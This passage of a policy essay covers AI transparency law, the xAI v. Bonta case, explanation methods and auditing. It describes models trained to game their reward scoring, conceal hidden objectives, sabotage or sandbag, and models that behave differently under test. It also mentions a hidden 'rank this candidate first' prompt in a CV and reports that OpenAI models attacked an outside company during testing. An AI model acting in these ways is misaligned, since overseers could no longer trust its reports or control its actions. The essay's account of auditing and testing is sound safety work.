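In its summary, the most detailed of the three, Anthropic tries to cover every topic on the list. Google's brief statement covers all its generative services together, from advertising to YouTube to its Gemini models, so readers can't use it to compare one Google product with another. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary also groups data across the company's systems.

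It is hard to establish that the vaguer answers are violations. A "high-level summary" of trillions of tokens has to leave nearly everything out, and the statute does not say how general the summary may be. "Publicly available data" does describe a source. Google's "may include" is probably the clearest shortfall, because the company could easily answer yes. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three gives enough information to protect anyone's personal data or copyright. That seems right, but it is a different complaint from non-compliance.

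Companies also have a good reason to be vague about their training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies for a central library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. After that, a developer's lawyers will carefully review any public statement about where its books came from.

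### Scoring disclosure

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers based at Stanford first published in 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets, and each indicator has a written criterion. The indicators cover how the company built the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (abilities, risks and tests) and what happens after release (distribution, use and effects). Companies can submit their own information and contest their scores before publication. The researchers collected what they could find on companies that did not take part in the latest round.

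The average in the December 2025 edition was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly because the researchers changed some indicators, which made the test harder, and added companies including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. IBM scored 95, followed by Anthropic on 46, Google on 41, OpenAI on 35 and Meta on 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes companies as especially opaque about how they acquire data and what the data are like.

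IBM's score is useful in the policy argument because it shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value the documentation, and it does not compete to build the most advanced models.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used only public documents for *AI Transparency Atlas*. They first read the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, while about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings.

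They then built a 100-point scorecard, including 25 points for safety tests, 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 15 for training data. A program searches the web for each item, and three language models judge by majority vote whether the documentation is detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Documentation was worst for tests of deceptive behaviour, losing 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model). It lost 124 of 200 on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

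xAI was among the best companies on this scorecard, with about 80%, in the same season that the Stanford index put it joint last. Both results can be right. The Atlas gives almost half its points for documentation about risks and safety tests, which xAI's model card discusses at length, while the index has many questions about data, labour and use that xAI leaves unanswered. The choice of weights also matters within the Atlas, where the results of red teaming are worth one point and a model's list of architectural details is worth four. A regulator who wanted to require a minimum "transparency score" would first have to decide what the information was for, and companies would then write documents to suit the formula. Neither score tests whether the published information is true.

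Providers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice documented only marginally more than those that did not, according to *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The study, by staff at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company, evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration. Most of its benchmark covers tasks such as summarising official texts, but it also rates providers' transparency against a set of questions.

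This is only weak evidence that the code changes little. Article 53 also binds non-signatories, so both groups had a reason to write documentation. Much of what a signatory promises to prepare also goes to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules) or to companies building on the model, so a public rating would miss it. The result is still discouraging for a town council choosing a model, because it can infer very little from a signature about how much documentation it will be able to read.

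### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues argue that policymakers who rely on data disclosure make three mistakes. The first, which they call a specification gap, is requiring information that would not achieve the law's aim even if every company complied fully. To show this, they sort disclosure into levels. The lowest is documentation, which describes the datasets or how the developer obtained them. Above it is access to the data, either through a lookup service for checking whether a given item is in the training set, through a sample, or in full. They then match each aim to the lowest level that would serve it.

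| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Does AB 2013 or the EU summary provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data include personal information | Description of the datasets | Yes, if the developer answers |
| Find out whether one's own data, book or picture is included | Lookup service | No |
| See whether the sources are varied | Description of sources and collection | Partly |
| Check that the data represent a population | Large random sample, or all the data | No |
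| Check that test questions did not leak into training | Lookup service | No |
| Know how the people who labelled the data were paid | Details of the workforce | No |

The fourth row matters most for a duty to remove dataset bias. Finding out whether women are underrepresented in a set of CVs requires counting them, and a description of the set's sources is no substitute. Even the count would not show whether the model is fair, because a developer can compensate for missing examples by giving the existing ones more weight. Shen and colleagues conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

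A lookup service would be the most useful addition for individuals, but no law requiring one was found. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. A search for exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations. A model can also reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by piecing it together from fragments, so a chatbot's reproduction of an author's work does not quite prove that the developer used it.

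The second mistake is to pass a disclosure rule without the means to enforce it. Shen and colleagues argue that nutrition labels, the supposed model for AI transparency, have a poor record. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamin content is also far easier to check than a training set, because nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer reported the number of data points correctly.

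AB 2013 contains no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can also sue under that law if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, but they can win only a court order or their money back. An author would have to show that she lost money because she wasn't told about the use of her book, not because the book was used. She would do better to sue for copyright infringement, and an honest disclosure would help her do that. A developer therefore risks a few thousand dollars if it discloses too little, but a fuller disclosure could expose it to a very large copyright claim. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

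Third, accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Home buyers in the United States receive so many forms that the forms do little to curb predatory lending, and a full account of a training set would be even harder to read. Customers need an alternative too, and if every model that writes good news copy trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no other good model to choose. Companies may also over-report. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products declared it, since over-reporting carries little risk for a manufacturer. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material looks like a similar precaution.

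The specification gap is the strongest of the three points because it follows from what the laws require and doesn't depend on predicting how people will behave. The other two rely heavily on evidence from food and finance, where the record is more mixed than the paper acknowledges. Manufacturers took trans fats out of many products once labels had to list them, years before the government banned them. This worked partly because shoppers and journalists could compare a single number across brands, which the AB 2013 summaries do not provide. Shen and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which each disclosure rule has one clear aim, a common format, a single place to file and an agency with the resources to enforce it. They expect journalists, academics and nonprofits to do most of the reading.

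### Contents and reasons

Orr makes the more basic objection that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer included them, and that people need those reasons before they can contest the decision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, which collect pages for training. Somebody decided how each crawler finds new pages and which it fetches first, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. If a speaker of a small language found that a model knew little about her country, the list would show her that the dataset had few pages in her language, but not whether the developer filtered them out, never found them or decided that they weren't worth the cost. These causes call for different remedies. Orr adds that developers usually write documentation afterwards and tidy up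 an improvised process, which makes their choices look inevitable.

This is right about current disclosures, but it slightly understates what the statute requires. Two of AB 2013's twelve topics concern reasons. A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's purpose and what it was trying to achieve by cleaning them. But a developer can answer both with "to improve quality and safety." Reasons are easier to make up than a description of a dataset's contents, and harder to check, so a law that required more of them might well produce more answers this vague. An outsider would learn more from documents the developer wrote at the time, such as the instructions to its data-cleaning team, but a company would call those trade secrets.

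Disclosure can also be useful when it falls well short of accountability in Orr's sense. A hospital choosing between two models may only want to know whether either was trained on medical literature. Popular AI describes an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's model Grok learned from her drawings. The summary won't tell her, but it may give her a source and a range of dates to check. Researchers who compare models need to know whether the test questions were in the training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of researchers made this point in support of AB 2013, along with others about personal and illegal material. A litigant can hold a company to its published statements. If Google's lawyers argued that its datasets contained no consumer information, for example, the litigant could point to the contrary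 statement on Google's website.

These people need specific answers rather than the developer's reasons, but the summaries so far give few specifics. Partial disclosure is defensible when it covers the right information, as the EU's list of domains does. The hospital and the illustrator learn little from a paragraph stating that a model was trained on public, licensed and synthetic data.

### xAI v. Bonta

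xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, in its view, gave away no secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more, and that the law was unconstitutional for three reasons. It would take the company's trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. It would force the company to speak, contrary to the First. And it was too vague to follow. xAI asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement against it while the case went on.

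On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasoning on trade secrets. A company has to identify its secret specifically enough to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows. xAI had written about AI companies in general and had conceded that many use overlapping datasets. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods unusual. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so xAI may do better with a more specific account, which it could ask to file under seal.

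The free-speech claim was a closer call and depended on how strictly the court should review the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass that test. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A third, easier test applies to some requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts, but the Supreme Court has mostly confined it to misleading advertising. Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that AB 2013 gives people information about a product they might use, as other commercial disclosures do, and that nothing in its text shows an attempt to influence the models' output.

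Even so, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He thought it implausible that a data summary would be useless to every consumer, but left open whether later evidence would show that high-level summaries have little value, or that the law requires more than it needs to. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint, and that a list of topics can be clear enough without being exhaustive.

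xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a brief that called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", in the words that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes, and that xAI had still not named a secret it would have to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speech against regulation, took the state's side. Its brief, which it summarises in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a relaxed standard of review when a law helps accurate information about commercial products to circulate.

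The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is hard for the state to answer because the statute's twelve topics are only a minimum. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal is only about the temporary injunction, so a win for either side would leave the constitutional claims undecided. In another case, the Ninth Circuit was willing to block only part of a disclosure law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

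The case makes AB 2013 hard to improve. If the summaries stay as vague as OpenAI's and Google's, xAI can argue that they do not advance the state's interest in informing consumers. If the state demands the detail that Shen and colleagues think necessary, the trade-secret claim gets stronger, because a lookup service or a sample would reveal something to competitors. Orr's proposal would also face a legal problem, because a company's reasons for its choices are harder to defend as plain fact than a list of sources.

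Confidential reporting might avoid much of this. Bernal's order distinguishes a duty to report to the government from a duty to inform the public directly, to which courts in the Ninth Circuit usually apply strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Rivals would not see a confidential report, so the company would have less to lose by being specific. But the hospital and the illustrator would not see it either, and would have to rely on a regulator to read it and act.

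## What it means to understand a model

Developers cannot read from a model's weights why it behaves as it does, so even a regulator with a developer's complete files would usually not learn this. A law could still require developers to understand their models, but "understand" has at least four meanings. If a bank uses a model to score loan applications, the bank might know enough to tell a rejected applicant why it turned her down. The developer might be able to predict how the model will score new applications, know what the network computes to produce a score, or know where the model is unreliable, for instance on applications from self-employed people.

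People can know what something does without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, and knew a good deal about its effects and dangers, before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

| What someone can do | Closest legal duty | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one decision to the person affected | US adverse-action notices; EU AI Act, Article 86 | Check whether the explanation matches the model and stays the same when repeated |
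| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Article 13, in part, through the accuracy figures in the instructions | Write down predictions for unseen cases, then run them |
| Identify the internal mechanism | None | Alter the supposed mechanism and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| State the limits of use | Article 13; Colorado SB 26-189 | Compare the stated limits with later failures |

### What the laws require

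US credit law contains the oldest and strictest of these duties. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and in 2023 that they could not simply choose the closest reason on a sample form.

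Article 86 of the EU AI Act is looser. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses and lets people seriously affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" might mean the reasons for the decision or only the steps taken to reach it. The duty falls on the deployer, so a bank that bought its model can explain little beyond what the developer told it under Article 13.

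Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires less still. Within 30 days, a deployer must send anyone it turns down a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The text does not mention reasons, although Davis Wright Tremaine calls this description an explanation of the decision. On a literal reading, it might be enough to write that an automated tool scored the application and that the company relied partly on the score. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules, which could require more. The applicant can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output, but the statute does not clearly require anyone to tell the applicant what those factors were.

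The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* compares the new law to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. For a loan applicant in Colorado, the federal notice is more useful than the state one. A lender can send only the federal notice if it also covers what the state requires.

Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about a tool's "known limitations". The word "known" weakens this duty, because a developer that never tested its tool on self-employed applicants has no known limitation to report. Article 13 is somewhat better because it also covers foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

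None of these laws requires anyone to know what happens inside the network. Researchers can test a claim about that by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A signal for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. If this account is right, replacing the Texas signal with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento. When he wrote this, researchers had traced only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

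### Fidelity

The usual measure of an explanation is its fidelity, which is how often the explanation's prediction matches the model's output. Suppose a credit model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 100. Of those it rejects, 50 have incomes below €20,000. The other 50 earn enough but have a gap in their employment. The bank's explanation is that the model rejects people with incomes below €20,000 and approves everyone else. It correctly predicts all 900 approvals and 50 of the rejections:

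$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{cases where prediction and output match}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{900 + 50}{1{,}000} = 0.95$$

Despite its high score, the explanation is wrong for half of the people who were rejected, and only rejected people receive a notice. Even the explanation "the model approves everybody" would score 90%. If most of the employment gaps were maternity leave, the 50 cases the explanation misses would also be the ones that might support a sex discrimination claim.

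A regulator could require separate fidelity scores for rejected applicants (50% here), women, and men. This would help a lot, but the regulator has to choose the groups in advance, and one reason to want an explanation is to find groups that nobody thought to check.

An explanation with perfect fidelity to a model's outputs on the test data can still be wrong about the rule the model follows. If everyone in the test data with an employment gap were a woman, a rule that applies to anyone with a gap and a rule that applies only to women with gaps would predict the same outputs. The fidelity score would therefore not show whether the model uses sex.

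### Experiments on explanation methods

Much of the early work concerned images. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of making these maps. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, starting from the layer nearest the output, and made the maps again. They also trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no real relationship between image and label to learn. A map that explains what a model has learned should change substantially in both cases.

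Maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed when the model's weights changed, so these methods failed the test. Maps from two simpler methods did change. People had trusted the failed methods because their maps outlined the bird or the digit in the image, but a plain edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model, produces very similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images used. Guided BackProp also passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. So failing on one dataset doesn't mean a method would fail on every dataset. Passing doesn't prove much either, since nobody knows what the correct map is.

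The common methods for explaining credit and hiring models are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an application, has the model score each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores near the original, with the weights serving as the explanation. SHAP divides the score among the facts in the application. Suppose the average applicant's risk of default is 10%, and the model puts one applicant's risk at 30% given only her debts, 20% given only her short time in her job, and 50% given both. Debt raises the risk by 20 points if added first and 30 if added second, so it gets the average, 25. Job tenure gets 15 by the same method, and together they account for the 40-point difference from the average applicant.

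The two methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. One described a loan denial in which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against. To measure this, the researchers compared the top $k$ factors from each method:

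$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of factors in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

If one explanation method lists debt, income and job tenure, and another lists debt, age and number of credit cards, they share one factor out of three, so their agreement is one third. Researchers compared six methods on four datasets and found that the explanations often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which ones they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

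LIME and SHAP can explain the same decision differently without either being wrong, because LIME describes what small changes to an application would do, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. But Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons that actually counted in the decision. A lender with six methods to choose from could pick the most convenient list of reasons, and an examiner would have trouble showing that it was false.

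Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. SHAP fills in missing facts with values from a random sample of other applicants. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a confident rejection from a German credit dataset for which rerunning the same procedure could produce a completely different top three factors. A lender can make the result repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but the result is not necessarily correct. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats stability and fidelity as distinct, and notes that SHAP's results also depend on how the data represent a fact. For example, a lender might record age in years or in bands.

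Dishonest developers can also design models to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both test the model on artificial applicants, some of them implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Such a model could recognise these applicants and treat them fairly while discriminating against real people. SHAP can mislead even when the developer is honest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that when sex and employment gaps are correlated, SHAP divides the credit between them according to that correlation, which may not match what caused the decision.

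A LIME or SHAP explanation can be checked against the model itself. If a lender blames an applicant's low score on her debts, it can lower the debts in her file and run the model again. If her score does not improve, debt was probably not the reason. This check is harder when the facts in a file depend on one another, but it uses the real model, and an examiner could repeat it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) therefore goes a bit too far when it concludes that these methods cannot support a real appeal because someone who challenges the explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model.

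Language models need different tools, because a single neuron in them typically responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal signals as combinations of a few "features", each ideally representing one concept. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small one might contain a billion concepts.

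Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested these tools in much the same way as saliency maps had been tested. They compared properly trained autoencoders with versions in which key parts stayed at or near random values. On an automated score for how interpretable the features are, the partly random versions got 0.87 and the properly trained ones 0.90. On a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as intended, the partly random versions got 0.73 and the properly trained ones 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore do not establish that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

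Researchers built artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The credit example has the same flaw on a small scale, since an explanation can score well by covering the common cases. A safety auditor is usually looking for something rare, such as a model that writes insecure code only for certain customers.

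### Blind audits

Researchers can test more directly whether anyone understands a model. One group plants a trait in it, and another group tries to find the trait without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, describes the best-known exercise. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training, even where users would not want the result. For instance, if the model had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it added chocolate. They also trained it not to admit this.

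Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one trait and four teams, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore repeated it with AI agents, which start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same exercise, so even these figures may overstate its ability.

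In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models. They planted fourteen traits, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, using two methods to instil each trait and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its trait, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

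Tools that read the network's internals helped somewhat on the easiest models and slightly lowered the success rate on those trained most strongly not to confess. Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the agent ignored it. In one case, the planted trait was cheating on test cases in programming contests. A sparse autoencoder revealed the format of such test cases, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent running on a current model would probably do better.

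Whether an audit succeeds depends heavily on how well the model hides the trait being looked for. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because evidence from individual conversations got lost in averages over some 2,100 of them. By contrast, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models trained to hide their abilities classified one of five correctly, then two of five with better tools, and raised false alarms about harmless models.

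These exercises are the closest thing to a pass-or-fail test of understanding, because they have a right answer. A regulator could set a standard that a developer couldn't meet with a well-written report alone, such as requiring an audit team to find eight of ten planted traits while wrongly flagging no more than one of ten clean models.

The result measures the auditors, however, and says less about the model that the developer wants to release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden trait of the kind in *AuditBench*, and that auditors find such traits 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that it has one anyway is

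$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 0.045,$$

so a clean audit cuts the risk by a little more than half. Even this is generous. The 58% allows ten guesses per model, and every model in the benchmark had a planted trait, so it provides no rate of false alarms.

Planted traits may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a trait tends to change a small, readable part of the network, while a trait that emerges over the whole of training could be more diffuse. Auditors can only practise on kinds of trait that somebody has thought of. They can also succeed without understanding the mechanism, since the best tools in *AuditBench* did not use the model's internals. Anthropic staff helped write all five studies, so replications without them would be useful.

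### Should the law require interpretability?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid after-the-fact explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that always matched a model would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. She would rather have courts and lenders use models that people can read in full. One of her examples uses a few rules about age, sex and past offences to predict rearrest roughly as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

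The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues state the common view that complex models often do better. Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful facts, such as loan histories, the gap is usually small or absent after a serious effort to build a readable model. Her argument is strong for such data, and the experiments on LIME and SHAP have strengthened it. It is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has a readable model that can do what they do. A readable rule can also be unfair, though people can at least see whether it uses a person's sex.

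Amodei is writing about language models. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would reliably reveal problems such as deception, but argues that a legal requirement for one makes no sense "at least at this stage", because it is "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He also considers it basically unacceptable to know nothing of how very powerful systems work, and reports that Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His objection is therefore to the timing. (Anthropic would have to comply with any such law, and he says that it hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.)

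The blind audits partly address his point about content, since a law could require a developer to find planted traits. They also support his caution, because a "brain scan" would depend on tools for examining a model's internals, and these have not yet outperformed skilful questioning.

Others argue that a mandate would advance the science, as mandates have in pollution control. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required new cars to cut certain emissions by about 90% within roughly five years, which no manufacturer knew how to do. Carmakers won extensions, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters. There is some sign of a similar effect in AI, as Adebayo and colleagues cite regulatory requirements as one reason for wanting explanations.

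Inspectors enforcing emissions rules could measure a car's exhaust. Credit law instead required lenders to give reasons, which gave them a use for software that generates reasons, whether or not those reasons are correct. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* observes that explanations are now used to demonstrate compliance, even though rerunning the software may change them. A mandate to "understand" language models would probably also lead developers to produce explanations whether or not they are correct. A mandate tied to blind audits might work better, because developers would have to invest in finding problems.

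### Which duties could be enforced

A duty simply to understand a model fails the first of the four conditions of enforceability, because nobody could tell whether a developer had complied. Rudin's rule, a lender's duty to give its principal reasons and a required score in a blind audit are all definite enough to meet that condition. The measure must also track the aim of the duty. The most convincing way to check a lender's reasons is to change the facts and rerun the model. For language models, blind audits come closest to tracking the aim, but they have the gaps already described.

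Giving outsiders access is harder. A rejected applicant can't rerun the bank's model, so she depends on an examiner who can. In a blind audit, someone other than the developer should choose and plant the traits, because otherwise the developer could practise detecting them. That means letting an outsider retrain a copy of the company's most valuable model. Developers would resist this, and their security concerns would be reasonable, particularly if the planted trait were sabotage.

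Penalties also differ widely. An applicant who doesn't get proper reasons for a credit refusal can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Colorado's statute creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. That grace period ends in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of an employee.

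## What a stress test can show

A developer that cannot explain its model can still run it and see what it does. Most duties to test rely on this, but "test" can mean several different activities.

Testers can examine a tool that ranks job applicants in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 1,000 CVs that recruiters have already ranked, and anyone can use it to compare tools. A red team might pose as an applicant who hides "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page. Stress tests include red teaming, but they can also use hard cases with no attacker, such as badly scanned CVs or careers with a ten-year gap. Evaluation is the general term for these and other ways of measuring a model, including experiments on what people can do with its help.

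Testers often combine these methods. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used benchmarks, simulated network attacks and tests of safeguards on one OpenAI model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, explains that safety benchmarks test the model, while a red team imitates real attacks on the whole product. A model that seems harmless alone may be dangerous once connected to a company's email.

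By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who played the Soviet side. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that this definition doesn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look, or what should happen to the results. A statute that only ordered "red teaming" would have the same gaps.

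### A test campaign under the EU code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't list the tests or set a pass mark. The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Under Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, developers who decline to sign the code may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

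Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help criminals attack a hospital's computers.

| Step | What the developer might do | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Describe how a gang could shut down the hospital's network | Cover four named risks and any other systemic risks the developer identifies, with written scenarios |
| Set the threat | Assume five skilled hackers with a month and €50,000 | Match the attackers' ability to get results from the model |
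| Draw out full ability | Switch off refusals, supply hacking tools, allow long runs | Use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model |
| Run | Let the model loose on a sealed copy of such a network | Provide qualified staff, access, computing power and enough time, for example 20 business days |
| Score | Count the runs in which it takes control | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
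| Report | Describe the set-up, the results and some typical runs | Send the EU's AI Office all relevant results and at least five random samples from each evaluation |
| Fix | Train the model to refuse, and block suspicious accounts | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria |
| Retest | Attack the repaired version | Assess the risk again, and usually update the report every six months for the most capable models |

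The code's four named risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but the code lists it as something developers should consider when they look for other risks.

A developer can make a stress test easier by assuming a weak attacker. For model theft, the code describes outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It sets no such standard for people who might misuse the model, so the developer chooses one.

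A low score may only show that the model refused the task or that the tester gave it poor tools, so testers need to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Under the code, evaluators should therefore have the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. That version is hazardous, and in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked an outside company during testing.

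Outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, must test the model. They may not depend on the developer financially or otherwise, and they should get adequate access, information and time. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it fails to find anyone qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is generous, since the developer runs the search. After release, the developer must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, and it can't normally hold up their findings for more than 30 business days.

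On paper, the code judges a developer by more than what its few rivals do, so the developer could not defend a weak test by pointing out that theirs were equally weak. The code defines "best practice" as what developers of such models accept, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice.

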